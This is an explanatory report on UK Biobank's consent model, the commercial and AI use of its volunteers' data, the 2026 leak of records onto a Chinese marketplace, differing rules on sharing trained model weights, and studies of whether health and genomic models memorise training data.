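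In 2019 *Science* reported allegations that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genetics laboratory, had planned to commercialise a gene chip. Sanger researchers had designed the chip, which reads many genetic variants at once, using DNA from African donors. Stellenbosch University in South Africa, which had supplied some of the samples, demanded them back, arguing that neither the donors' consent nor its agreement with Sanger allowed a commercial product. Sanger denied wrongdoing.

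The chip resembles a trained model in that it would have contained what researchers learned from the samples but not the samples themselves. Stellenbosch could object because it had a contract with Sanger and somebody told it what was happening. Individual donors would have had no such contract, and nobody would have told them.

### What participants say

Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *The research relationship*, asked UK Biobank volunteers what their consent meant to them. The study grew out of a disagreement about biopsies and other tissue that hospitals had kept with patients' records. UK Biobank wanted to use this tissue, but about half of the respondents to its survey hadn't realised that their records might include tissue. The Human Tissue Authority, the British regulator, said that consent should ensure people aren't surprised by how others use their contributions, and that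 UK Biobank might need to ask for consent again.

The researchers ran 12 focus groups with 94 UK Biobank volunteers between November 2022 and August 2023. The groups discussed a story about a skin biopsy, then which uses of records and samples were acceptable. Participants didn't want UK Biobank to ask for their consent again, even if they had forgotten what they had signed. They thought repeated requests would waste money, make consent a formality and lead people to leave the study. They also thought UK Biobank was better placed than they were to judge research ethics. One advised it to "choose your researchers carefully and let them get on with it".

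Thompson and colleagues conclude that volunteers see consent as the beginning of a relationship, and that biobanks should put more effort into that relationship than into the wording of old forms. This is the best available answer to Barn, because it suggests that many volunteers knowingly delegated these decisions and never meant to approve a list of uses.

The UK Biobank discussion groups are weaker evidence about commercial AI. The discussions were about tissue, not companies or algorithms. Ninety of the 94 participants were white, none came from the most deprived areas, and people who choose to spend an afternoon discussing UK Biobank probably like it more than most. The researchers were working for UK Biobank's ethics committee, and a member of its staff attended each group to answer questions afterwards.

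One participant trusted UK Biobank partly because there hadn't been "any scandal about Biobank that I've noticed". The last group met about three months before The Observer published *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms*, and long before April 2026, when UK Biobank discovered de-identified participant data for sale in China (UK Biobank, 2026). Such events matter more if consent is a continuing relationship than if it is a signature on a form. Thompson and colleagues also want biobanks to tell volunteers who uses their data and who benefits, and they accept that some new activities may need new consent. A biobank that followed their advice would have to tell its volunteers about any AI companies using their data.

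### What surveys show about companies

Surveys consistently find that people trust universities and doctors with their data more than they trust companies. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question.

A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute comes closest to addressing commercial AI training. The institutes asked more than 3,500 people in Britain about public bodies sharing their data with private companies to train AI systems, and 83% were concerned. The question wasn't limited to health data, and someone can be concerned about an arrangement and still accept it.

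Ipsos MORI found more tolerance in a 2016 survey for Wellcome, the medical charity, when it made the trade-off explicit. Asked to choose, 61% preferred to let commercial organisations use health data rather than lose the research, and 25% would rather the research didn't happen. In a separate question, 17% didn't want companies to have their health data under any circumstances. A biobank that offers only all-or-nothing broad consent either loses such people or enrols them without their noticing that companies may use their data.

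The largest comparison, published in 2020, covered 36,268 people in 22 countries. They were most willing to donate DNA and health information to a medical doctor and least willing to donate it to a for-profit researcher.

People also forget, or never take in, what they hear about companies. *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare*, a 2025 study at a Canadian teaching hospital, asked patients who had joined its biobank what they remembered from the consent discussion. 87% recalled that they were donating biological material, 48% that other hospitals or universities might use it, and only 20% that for-profit drug companies might. The study measured memory, not willingness, but it gives reason to doubt that one sentence about companies in a leaflet does much to make people expect commercial use. The 2014 article *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization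 of biobanks* treats disclosure of commercial use as a requirement of informed consent, partly because it affects whether people take part.

### Would another kind of consent have caught it?

Three alternatives to broad consent are meant to give volunteers more control or information. Tiered consent offers choices at the start, such as accepting academic research but refusing companies. Dynamic consent lets people change their choices over time, usually through a website. "Demonstrated" consent, which Barnes and colleagues proposed in 2025, would show donors what happens to their samples without asking them to manage anything. Each sample would have a unique digital token on a blockchain, a ledger designed so that nobody can alter past entries, and donors could ask a chatbot about the record.

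| Model | Would it have caught a commercial AI use? | What does it cost? | Whom does it exclude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Only if the access committee objected | Little, beyond running the committees | Anyone who rejects one kind of research |
| Tiered | Yes, if company use was a separate choice | Sorting every dataset by volunteers' choices | Few volunteers, though companies get a less representative sample |
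| Dynamic | Yes, if the biobank described the project as commercial | A permanent platform and regular contact | People who are offline, have lost mental capacity or have died |
| Demonstrated | Only afterwards, and only if the record was complete | A blockchain and a chatbot, both of which need checking | Small biobanks and people who distrust AI |

Dynamic consent gives volunteers the most control, but it requires a lot of effort from them. Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*, warn of choice overload and consent fatigue. The focus-group participants had similar fears. Age is another difficulty for UK Biobank, whose volunteers were 40 to 69 when they joined and are now roughly 56 to 89. Some have died or developed dementia, and the original consent form lets research on their data continue.

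Alexiou and colleagues also doubt that demonstrated consent would deliver the transparency it promises. The chatbot could make mistakes, and donors who saw the ledger only through it could not check what it told them. They also ask why a private ledger would be better than an ordinary database. A record that nobody can alter also conflicts with the GDPR's right to erasure. They leave open whether donors who ignored the chatbot, probably most of them, would remain under broad consent.

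All these models deal with the point when somebody applies for data. They would cover a company that applied in its own name, but probably not a university that trained an AI model for research and licensed it to a company three years later, unless the biobank required researchers to report the change. Barn's first embryo-screening example moved from an academic project to a company in roughly this way. A volunteer who found out afterwards could withdraw, but according to the leaflets, UK Biobank can't remove anyone's data from analyses that researchers have already done.

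Tiered consent is the easiest improvement for a new biobank. A single question about use by companies, like Amsterdam's, would let the minority who never want commercial use refuse it. An existing biobank could put the same question to the volunteers it can still reach. UK Biobank currently offers three levels of withdrawal, which end contact, access to new records, or all further use. None lets a volunteer stay in the study but refuse use by companies.

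## What has happened to the data that volunteers gave UK Biobank?

Broad consent leaves the biobank to choose who may use the data and to keep control of it afterwards. UK Biobank has had trouble with both. In 2023 a newspaper reported that UK Biobank had approved projects by firms that serve the insurance industry. In 2026 people it had never approved offered volunteers' records for sale on a Chinese website.

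### How researchers get access

Universities, charities, governments and companies from almost any country can apply to UK Biobank on the same terms to do health-related research in the public interest. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, which its board set up after the Chinese listings, described the process in a June 2026 report. An institution must have a track record of legitimate health research and can't operate from a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Its researchers describe their project and the data they need, and agree to publish their findings and return their results for others to use. They don't need their own ethics approval, because UK Biobank's covers them.

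The institution then signs a material transfer agreement, which normally lasts three years. UK Biobank won't negotiate the terms. The institution may use the data only for the approved project, may not sell it or pass it on, and must delete its copies at the end.

UK Biobank relies heavily on self-reporting by institutions, which certify every year that they are complying. Staff also compare publications and patents with the approved project, and check that the authors are registered researchers. These checks work for academics, who publish a lot. A company that used the data for an unapproved product without publishing or patenting anything would probably pass them.

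The limits of a project have also become vaguer. At first, researchers received specific data to answer a specific question. In 2016 and 2017, when genetic data on the whole cohort became available, the access committee began to allow broad datasets for exploratory work. Broad access suits machine learning, which looks for patterns nobody has specified in advance, but makes it harder to tell when someone has gone beyond the approved purpose.

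### From downloads to a platform

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it let them download copies of its data, as most research databases did at the time. Over the next 12 years, researchers on more than 4,000 projects received data this way.

The first reason to stop letting researchers download the data was its size. Whole-genome sequences for 500,000 people take up petabytes, far more than most institutions could download. With £20 million from Wellcome, UK Biobank commissioned an online Research Analysis Platform, which an American software company runs on servers in Britain. Researchers analyse the sequences there and have never been able to download them. They could still download everything else until mid-2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default for all data.

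The roughly 3,000 projects that already had copies could keep them until their agreements ended. Others could ask for an exemption. According to UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption*, acceptable reasons included software that the platform lacked, prohibitive cloud costs, and a need for more graphics processors than it could supply. Researchers training large AI models are among those most likely to need that many processors, so the exemption suited them well.

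### What companies paid for

Companies also pay to add data. In 2019 four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) agreed to pay half of the £200 million cost of sequencing the volunteers' genomes. Wellcome and UKRI, the British government's research funder, paid the rest. In return the companies got access to the data nine months before other researchers. They could use the new platform from late 2020, according to UK Biobank's committee, while everyone else waited until September 2021.

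Strictly speaking, this was an exception to equal terms. With a nine-month lead, a company can look for the most obvious drug targets and apply for patents before universities see the data. But public and charitable funders would otherwise have had to find another £100 million or wait longer for the sequences, and any approved academic can now use them. The arrangement seems reasonable for science, though a volunteer who had read only that companies "would have access" might not have expected them to get it before academics.

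Some company work on the samples does not depend on drug companies' money. In October 2026 Sovereign AI, a programme backed by the British government, awarded IMU Biosciences £1.57 million to profile the immune cells in 80,000 UK Biobank blood samples. The company plans to return the data for approved researchers to use, according to EconoTimes' *Sovereign AI Awards £1.57 Million for 80,000-Sample Immune Study* (2026).

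### The insurance dispute

The Observer reported in November 2023 that UK Biobank had approved several projects by firms that work for insurers. The firms included ReMark, an insurance consultancy; Lydia AI, which produces health scores; and Club Vita, which analyses how long people live. The newspaper also found that until February 2006 UK Biobank's website had promised not to give insurers even anonymised data.

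UK Biobank replied that this promise predated recruitment and that volunteers had joined on the basis of revised information. That information included the promise about insurers that Barn thinks the public misunderstood. UK Biobank also said that the firms had received only de-identified data, for health research.

The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. A volunteer may worry that an insurer will look up their record and raise their premium, and de-identification largely prevents that. But an insurer could also use a model trained on the volunteers' records to set premiums for its customers, and removing names from the records does not protect those customers, most of whom never volunteered.

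The access test, as the access committee described it in 2026, still depends on the applicant's track record and the project, not the applicant's industry. An insurance project that aims to improve health could therefore be acceptable, but someone has to judge whether that is its real aim. The committee refers some applications to ethics advisers or to a panel of participants.

### Data on code-sharing sites

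The next dispute centred on researchers rather than a company. Scientific journals commonly ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers have uploaded volunteers' data along with it. The Guardian reported on this in March 2026. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026), an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, says that by then UK Biobank had sent at least 80 legal takedown notices to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates. A takedown removes the file from GitHub, but not from the computer of anyone who has already copied it.

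UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), told participants that after 14 years there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". Luc Rocher and Jessica Morley, who study data and health technology at Oxford and Yale, accuse UK Biobank of playing down the exposure. They argue that a combination of common demographic and health details is often unique to one record, so someone who knows a few facts about a person can find their record, even in an incomplete dataset.

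A rough calculation supports them. UK Biobank withholds exact dates of birth but gives the month and year. Its volunteers were aged 40 to 69, so birth month and sex divide them into about 720 groups of roughly 700 people each. If each person has five hospital dates over ten years, about one of the 700 would have been in hospital on any given day. A colleague who knows that you took part, your date of birth and the date of your operation could therefore narrow half a million records down to one or two.

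To make volunteers harder to identify, UK Biobank removes names, free-text notes and rare occupations, blurs faces in brain scans, and gives locations only to the nearest kilometre or more. Its committee puts known re-identifications without the participant's help at fewer than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. But this counts only the cases UK Biobank has heard about, and someone who recognised a neighbour would have no reason to report it. The committee accepts that a "motivated actor" could identify someone by combining the data with public information, though not easily. The committee's chair nevertheless assured volunteers in a covering letter that researchers receive no "indirectly identifiable information", which is hard to defend when the data includes birth months and diagnoses.

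### The sale listings

On 14 April 2026, the day the BMJ editorial appeared, an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer participant-level data.

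UK Biobank gives each project its own set of codes for the volunteers, so its analysts could match even a seller's screenshot with the project that had received those codes. They traced the listings to hospitals with approved projects:

- The listing in the original email offered records on all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses. It came from a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher said that a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials, exported the data and put it up for sale.
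- Another dataset came from Tongji Hospital, which gave a similar explanation. A temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account.
- The third case is still unexplained. A screenshot in the listing matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher got a dataset from the seller and found that it wasn't theirs. UK Biobank traced that dataset to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how codes from the Beijing project ended up in the listing.

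UK Biobank banned Second Xiangya, Tongji and the two hospitals in the Beijing project. A second informant then accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, of using participant-level data without authorisation. UK Biobank couldn't link the informant's sample to any project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to Soochow University.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. This is plausible, since Alibaba removed the listings quickly, but the evidence is limited. Xianyu only carries advertisements, and sellers deliver the goods elsewhere, for example through an online storage service. The committee also concedes that it relied heavily on the institutions' own accounts, had little opportunity to verify them, and doesn't know what motivated the sellers. Sellers did supply datasets to investigators, including one with real participant-level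 records.

### How the records got out

In August 2024 engineers marked every file that UK Biobank supplied through the platform as non-downloadable. But researchers still had to be able to download their results, such as tables and charts, to publish them. The platform didn't check whether these results contained participant-level data, so a user could modify a file of such data, save it as results and download it. UK Biobank's rules prohibited this, and researchers had to complete training on those rules.

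The committee believes this is what happened in all three cases. The explanation fits the two borrowed accounts well. It is less certain for the Beijing listing, because nobody knows how the data got there and many projects also held copies from before 2024. UK Biobank has been examining the platform's logs, which go back to mid-2024 and may be incomplete.

Borrowed log-ins were only part of the problem, since a registered researcher could have exported the same file. UK Biobank had already introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, but a colleague willing to share a password can usually share the second proof too.

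UK Biobank knew that its platform lacked an output check. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government not to put GP records on the platform until it had one, but it left hospital diagnoses and other data there without that protection. It had estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and decided to commission an automated system, with tenders starting in February 2026. If each person cost £50,000 a year, the staff would have cost about £4 million a year, or £140 for each of the 28,582 researchers it emailed when the platform closed. That is substantial for a charity, but small compared with £200 million for sequencing.

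A month before the listings came to light, the campaign group medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to lack output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it. UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, a British framework that covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. But for outputs it had been reviewing researchers' publications rather than inspecting the files they took away.

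### The copies that remain

An output check can't do anything about the copies that researchers downloaded earlier. The committee's figures give an idea of how many there are:

| Group | Approximate number | What should happen to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions allowed to download before August 2024 | 1,500 | Deletion when the project ends |
| Institutions whose agreements have expired without confirmed deletion | 700 | Deletion now |
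| Institutions with exemptions granted after the change | 200 | Deletion when the exemption ends, typically at the end of 2026 |
| Projects still running with downloaded data in April 2026 | 1,200 | Deletion by April 2027 |

If the 700 institutions are all among the 1,500, nearly half haven't confirmed that they deleted the data. Some probably deleted it but never filled in the form. UK Biobank's records may not have helped. More than a decade after the first project began, its website marked only 40 of about 3,489 projects as complete, according to medConfidential.

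The number of copies matters because a single copy can contain records on most of the volunteers. If each of the 700 institutions had a one in a thousand chance of leaking its copy in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 50%. With a one in a hundred chance each, a leak would be almost certain.

The committee wants UK Biobank to obtain confirmation that data has been deleted and to audit institutions, starting with the riskiest. The agreements allow audits, but an auditor can't prove that nobody kept a copy on a laptop. UK Biobank can probably put the most pressure on institutions by restricting future access. When the platform reopens, it will admit only institutions that have confirmed deletion for their finished projects. This gives active universities a strong reason to comply, but a hospital or company that has no further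 use for UK Biobank has almost none.

### Breaches and permitted commercial use

The sale listings and the insurance dispute were different kinds of failure, though they are often mentioned together as examples of volunteers' data falling into the wrong hands. In the insurance case, UK Biobank approved the firms' access and, as far as anyone has shown, they kept to their agreements, but critics think UK Biobank should have refused them. Everyone agrees that the sellers in the listings broke the rules. The approved projects in that case belonged to hospitals and universities, not companies.

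Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, similarly argue that the main concern in the Chinese case is the unauthorised movement of data out of approved research, rather than commercial involvement or international collaboration. They want biobanks to keep overseeing data after granting access, instead of relying on the initial review.

This is right about the listings, but better security wouldn't have settled the insurance dispute. A perfect output check would still have let ReMark or Lydia AI take away their results. Excluding companies wouldn't have prevented the sales either, since academics accounted for the exposures that UK Biobank has traced in the Chinese case. The rule giving academics and companies equal access may be unfair to companies in one respect, because people tend to assume that universities are the safer users.

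Some critics have also focused on China, which accounted for one in five successful applications, according to Rocher and Morley. UK Biobank had encouraged Chinese researchers to apply, and a senior official of the Medical Research Council, one of its main funders, attended a meeting in Beijing in 2019 for that purpose. The three listings were all from Chinese hospitals, but investigators looked on a Chinese marketplace after a tip about it, so the listings are weak evidence about whether researchers in other countries are more careful. No one has published a similar national pattern for the code-sharing problem.

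### How many volunteers left

UK Biobank announced the breach on 23 April, the same day that the technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament. It then emailed or wrote to about 425,000 volunteers. Many had already heard the news from the media, and the committee found that this delay upset people more than anything else.

By 22 May, 276 people had asked to withdraw. Of these, 158 had confirmed, 109 were undecided or hadn't replied, and 9 had changed their minds. The confirmed withdrawals were about 1 in 2,700 of the people contacted. Thirty-one people withdrew after the insurance story, and 166 after earlier stories about researchers in China.

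These numbers are low, which fits what volunteers told Thompson and colleagues in focus groups, where many preferred to leave decisions to UK Biobank. They also show that most people who knew about the breach didn't think it bad enough to leave a study they had supported for more than 15 years. But 158 withdrawals is more than usual for an entire year, given that about 2,000 people have withdrawn fully since recruitment began.

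The number of withdrawals is a poor measure of consent. Nobody knows how many people read the message. Withdrawing doesn't remove copies that a seller or former researcher already has, so a volunteer angry about the breach gains little protection and gives up a contribution to medical research. Someone who objects only to companies using the data has no option to say so. About 57,000 volunteers have died and can't respond, and UK Biobank has no valid contact details for another 9,000.

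The 31 withdrawals after the insurance story are a closer test of volunteers' views on commercial use, but they don't reveal much either. UK Biobank wrote to everyone about the listings but not about that story. A low withdrawal rate is good evidence that volunteers still want the study to continue. It doesn't show whether they agree with each use of their data, let alone whether they expected companies to train AI models on it.

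### The committee's recommendations and the critics

UK Biobank's board accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations:

1. Inform a standing committee of the board within 24 hours of an incident.
2. Be able to contact every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of UK Biobank's own security.
4. Review the whole access process, including tougher sanctions.
5. Create a security team that looks for misuse and exposed data.
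6. Have researchers delete downloaded copies, and audit them.
7. Stop participant-level data from leaving the platform.
8. Commission research on the risk of re-identification, including by newer AI models.
9. Reconsider how much risk of exposure the board will accept.

The seventh would have prevented the exports, if the committee is right about how they happened. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the end of participant-level downloads the most important change, because the old system was "built on trust". The fifth matters because the internet monitoring service UK Biobank was already paying for didn't detect any of the listings. An independent risk expert who advised the committee thought UK Biobank might never have known about them without the anonymous email.

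BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) calls the committee independent, which is an overstatement. All five members already sat on UK Biobank committees, and one chaired the committee that decides on access. UK Biobank's general counsel, who is also its data protection officer, served as secretary and was one of the executives the committee interviewed. The committee's report is still frank about UK Biobank's failings, but an outside body might have examined more closely why the platform operated for so long without an output check.

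medConfidential was blunter, writing that "It has all leaked" and that the committee's report didn't tell anyone so. There is something in this, since one seller advertised records on every volunteer. But the claim is too broad if it includes the genome sequences, which were never downloadable in the ordinary way, and nobody has reported finding them on sale.

Rocher and Morley worry that if people stop trusting British health databases, AI developers will use data from other countries, and Britain will come to depend on models trained elsewhere that may work less well for its patients. They are not arguing for keeping the data locked away, but in their view commercial use depends on better security. The committee's concern about AI was that models trained on the records might reproduce them.

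### The regulators

The Health Research Authority oversees the ethics committees that approve biobanks in England. In *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026), dated 24 April, it announced an investigation into whether there had been a serious breach of UK Biobank's approval. That approval dated from 2021 and was due for review in the same month as the listings, but the authority had extended it by six months at UK Biobank's request. The authority's chief executive blamed people who had "operated outside of the agreed rules" and praised UK Biobank for suspending access quickly.

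The Information Commissioner's Office asked UK Biobank for information. The Office's criminal investigators are also looking into whether a third party committed an offence by obtaining or disclosing personal data without permission. That offence applies only to personal data, so a prosecutor would have to show that the coded records can still be traced to people. This would contradict any assurance to volunteers that the records can't be traced to them.

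Murray had promised new rules on the control of research data. On 2 July the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) set out what the government expects of organisations that give approved users access to genomic data. BioNews reports that the guidance is based on the Five Safes. UK Biobank will also have to satisfy NHS England before it can hold GP records on the platform.

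### The reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, stopping analyses that were still running, and told researchers it expected to reopen in early May. Students missed thesis deadlines, and companies and academics worried about projects they had paid for. By July, the expected reopening had moved to September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that all projects would get an extra six months.

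Under his plan, researchers will at first be able to analyse data but not take any results away. Later, staff will check a limited number of files by hand. An automated check should follow by early 2027, although the committee's more detailed timetable schedules its final component for between April and June. UK Biobank has stopped accepting requests for new download exemptions and aims to accept new research projects again in late 2026.

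UK Biobank missed its September target for reopening the platform. It first needed outside experts to confirm that the platform was secure, and approval from the public bodies that supply health records. On 22 October Collins said that a security firm had confirmed this but that the government and the health-data bodies had yet to approve, according to Caixin's Chinese news report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). On 26 November the University of Manchester invited researchers to a 16 December briefing on the "staged reopening" (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

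If the extra six months also apply to projects with downloaded data, the last copies would be due for deletion in October 2027 instead of April. UK Biobank could avoid this delay by giving those projects more time on the platform while still requiring them to delete their own copies by the original date.

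## Are a model's weights still research data?

UK Biobank is building an output check to keep volunteers' records on its platform. But researchers who train a model on those records also produce a file of weights, which a company may want more than the records. A good disease-prediction model can let an insurer or a software firm benefit from half a million medical histories without seeing any of them. A company's access to the model depends on whether the weights count as the researcher's own work or as another form of the data.

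A model's weights can resemble either published statistics or the data behind them. Researchers routinely publish numbers calculated from patients' records, and nobody treats a finding that smoking doubles the risk of a disease as patient data. Weights are also numbers calculated from everyone's records, which suggests that researchers should be free to share them. But a large model has millions or billions of weights, enough to store some individual records, and a user may be able to extract those records.

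European data-protection law allows either answer. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Institutions that hold health data have written their own rules, which differ widely.

### What three data holders allow

Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, a researcher who trains a model on participant-level data owns both its architecture (the design of the network) and its weights. The researcher must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can supply them to other approved researchers like any other result. The researcher may also give or license the trained model to outsiders on reasonable terms. However, UK Biobank regards passing on a model as giving away the data itself, and forbids it, if the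 model could retrieve participants' records, generate equivalent ones ("actual or synthetic"), or otherwise give its user something comparable to working with the records.

The researcher decides whether a model falls under the exception. UK Biobank also sets no condition on that page about how the recipient uses the model, although applicants for the data must have a health-related purpose. Owning the weights is worth less than it sounds, because even if a company pays for an exclusive licence, an approved competitor may be able to get the same weights from UK Biobank for its own research.

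The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, is stricter about the human genomic data that it supplies only to approved applicants, under controlled access. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, an NIH notice issued in March 2025, classifies generative models trained on this data, including their weights, as "Data Derivatives". Approved users may still build such models with NIH's permission, but may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must delete the models when the project closes, though they can ask to renew it. Deletion is a heavy requirement, which American regulators have otherwise imposed on companies that misused data.

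NIH's notice covers only generative models and leaves open whether the weights of a model that predicts someone's disease risk are also derivatives.

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) has the simplest rule. Researchers can't take AI models out of its trusted research environment, which holds data from long-running British population studies, under any circumstances. They can't bring in pre-trained models either, so they have to train their own from scratch. This would have ruled out Foresight, whose developers started from Meta's Llama 2. Researchers who want to add AI to an approved project need fresh ethics approval, which in practice means a new application. UK LLC last changed its policy in May 2026. It expects to relax the ban on bringing in pre-trained models, but has not said the same about the ban on taking models out.

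A complete ban is hard to enforce without a definition of an AI model. A researcher who fits a simple equation to the data and publishes its ten coefficients has, in a sense, published a trained model. UK LLC presumably doesn't mean to stop that, since the environment exists so that researchers can report such results, but it hasn't said which models the ban covers.

### Has NIH changed its rule?

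NIH described its restrictions as temporary. In its May 2025 *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, NIH asked how developers could stop models from memorising and leaking genomic data, and promised guidance on keeping and sharing the models. The comment period closed that July.

The draft policy that NIH (2025) published in December would specify which kinds of human data need controlled access, but it doesn't contain the promised guidance or mention AI models. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) responded by urging the agency to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments, which would help researchers build models but not necessarily take them elsewhere. NIH published the responses in April as *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). It doesn't appear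 to have issued the guidance since, so the temporary pause apparently still applies.

The draft's proposal for imputation servers may indicate what NIH would accept for generative models. Geneticists use these servers to fill gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing it with a reference panel of other people's genomes. Users upload data and receive results but never see the panel. NIH proposes letting approved users run such servers on controlled-access data if they protect the panel against attacks, meet NIH security standards, and have a federal agency fund or operate the server. If NIH treated generative models the same way, outsiders could query a model but not hold its weights, and a company couldn't host one without federal backing.

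### The same model under each rule

A hypothetical university team has the medical and genetic records of 400,000 people and trains two models to help doctors prevent heart attacks. The predictor takes a patient's history and returns one number, the risk of a heart attack in the next ten years. The generator continues the history, one diagnosis after another, as Foresight does. A company that makes software for doctors wants to buy both models.

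| Source of the records | What the company can get of the predictor | What it can get of the generator | When the project ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | The trained model, if the team concludes that nobody could use it to retrieve or recreate records | The architecture without the weights | The team keeps the weights, and UK Biobank has a copy |
| NIH controlled access | Unclear, because the 2025 notice covers only generative models | Access for staff who are approved users working with the team | The team deletes the generator |
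| UK LLC | No trained model | No trained model | Neither model leaves the environment |

The company can still read the team's published findings, such as which combinations of illnesses precede heart attacks. It can also apply to UK Biobank for the records and train its own generator. But it couldn't sell that generator to hospitals without UK Biobank approval, because the same exception would apply to its customers.

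The UK Biobank rule seems the most sensible of the three in principle, since a ten-year risk score is much less likely to expose anyone than a model that writes medical histories. It is also the hardest to apply, because the team has to know what its model could reveal to a determined user and has a financial interest in the answer.

### How a model can reveal its training data

A model usually learns to predict its training examples from patterns that many of them share, such as diabetes often preceding kidney disease. But if a record is unusual or appears many times, a model with spare capacity may reduce its errors further by storing the record itself, which is called memorisation. Someone who prompts the model with the beginning of the record may then get the rest.

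Researchers test for this in two main ways. In an extraction test, they try to make the model produce its training data. They often plant random sequences, known as canaries, so that they know exactly what to look for and can rule out a lucky guess. One measure of the result is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the planted sequence)

The rank is the planted sequence's position when the model orders all possible sequences from most to least likely. A sequence of 64 random DNA letters has 4⁶⁴, or 2¹²⁸, possible values. If the model ranks the planted sequence first, its exposure is 128 bits, and the model has memorised it completely. If the sequence ranks halfway down the list, its exposure is 1 bit, as expected for a model that had never seen it.

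In a membership-inference test, the researcher already has a record and tries to find out whether the developers trained the model on it. Models tend to predict records from their training data more accurately than other records. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen outside one as more likely to be in the training data. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Membership of UK Biobank reveals little except that someone volunteered, but membership of a dataset from an HIV clinic would reveal a diagnosis.

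### What tests of health and genomic models have found

It is hard to test whether a medical model has memorized patient records, because a correct guess may come from sound medical inference. A model that suggests HIV for a patient with a very low count of certain immune cells is doing what a doctor would do, but one that suggests HIV for someone who only has a sore knee may be reproducing that person's record.

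Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tried to separate the two. They tested EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next codes in a hospital record, by prompting it with partial records of patients from its training data. They removed any codes that revealed the diagnosis, then checked whether the model produced a sensitive one involving infectious disease, substance abuse or mental health.

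- Given only a patient's age, the model was little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62 for telling patients who had the diagnosis from those who didn't. It never gave anyone more than a 30% chance of a sensitive diagnosis.
- Given the first 50 codes, its AUCs rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. It flagged 202 patients for a mental-health diagnosis and was right about 72% of them.
- A membership-inference test on 10,000 records found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others.

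The improvement with longer prompts doesn't prove memorisation, since 50 codes contain many medical clues. In one case that the researchers counted as a failure, the model suggested alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with a history of falls, which a doctor might also suspect. When they changed the ages in two other flagged prompts, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests it was relying on general patterns. They still recommend extra care with rare diagnoses and patients over 85, because those people are easier to identify if data leaks.

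Models trained on DNA can memorise much more. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, each on 1,000 short stretches of DNA, and planted 100 canaries among them, some once and others up to 20 times. Evo, a model with 7 billion parameters, reproduced every canary planted among real DNA, including those that appeared only once. DNABERT-2, a smaller model that learns by filling in gaps instead of predicting the next letter, reproduced 12–15%, however often the canaries appeared. A small model that the researchers built reproduced about a tenth of the canaries that appeared once and 88–100% of those that appeared 20 times. Membership inference worked moderately well on all four models, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79.

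The researchers deliberately used a small dataset, where memorisation is most likely. Their results are therefore a serious warning for a hospital that fine-tunes a huge model on a few hundred patients, but a weaker one for a model trained on a large biobank. None of the DNA came from a human cohort.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, attacked the publicly released 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 without fine-tuning it or planting anything. They prompted it with 300 or 500 letters of DNA from viruses that infect bacteria, or from plasmids (small loops of DNA found mostly in bacteria), and generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters for each prompt. They suspected memorisation where several continuations agreed. Of the 888 groups of matching continuations they found, 85 (9.57%) matched at least 500 letters of training data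 almost exactly.

Related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so the model could have produced some of these matches without memorising a particular sequence. The researchers found 22 continuations that matched only one training record. After they excluded cases with a nearly identical relative in the collection the prompts came from, 11 remained. Even a stricter screen left four, and the attack required only access to the model's output.

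The 9.57% figure doesn't apply to people, because Mao and colleagues required 99% identity for a match, and two people's DNA typically differs at only about one letter in a thousand. A model could therefore produce matches by writing ordinary human DNA, without revealing anything about any individual. A useful test on a human cohort would have to look for the rare variants that distinguish one volunteer from another, which none of these three studies did.

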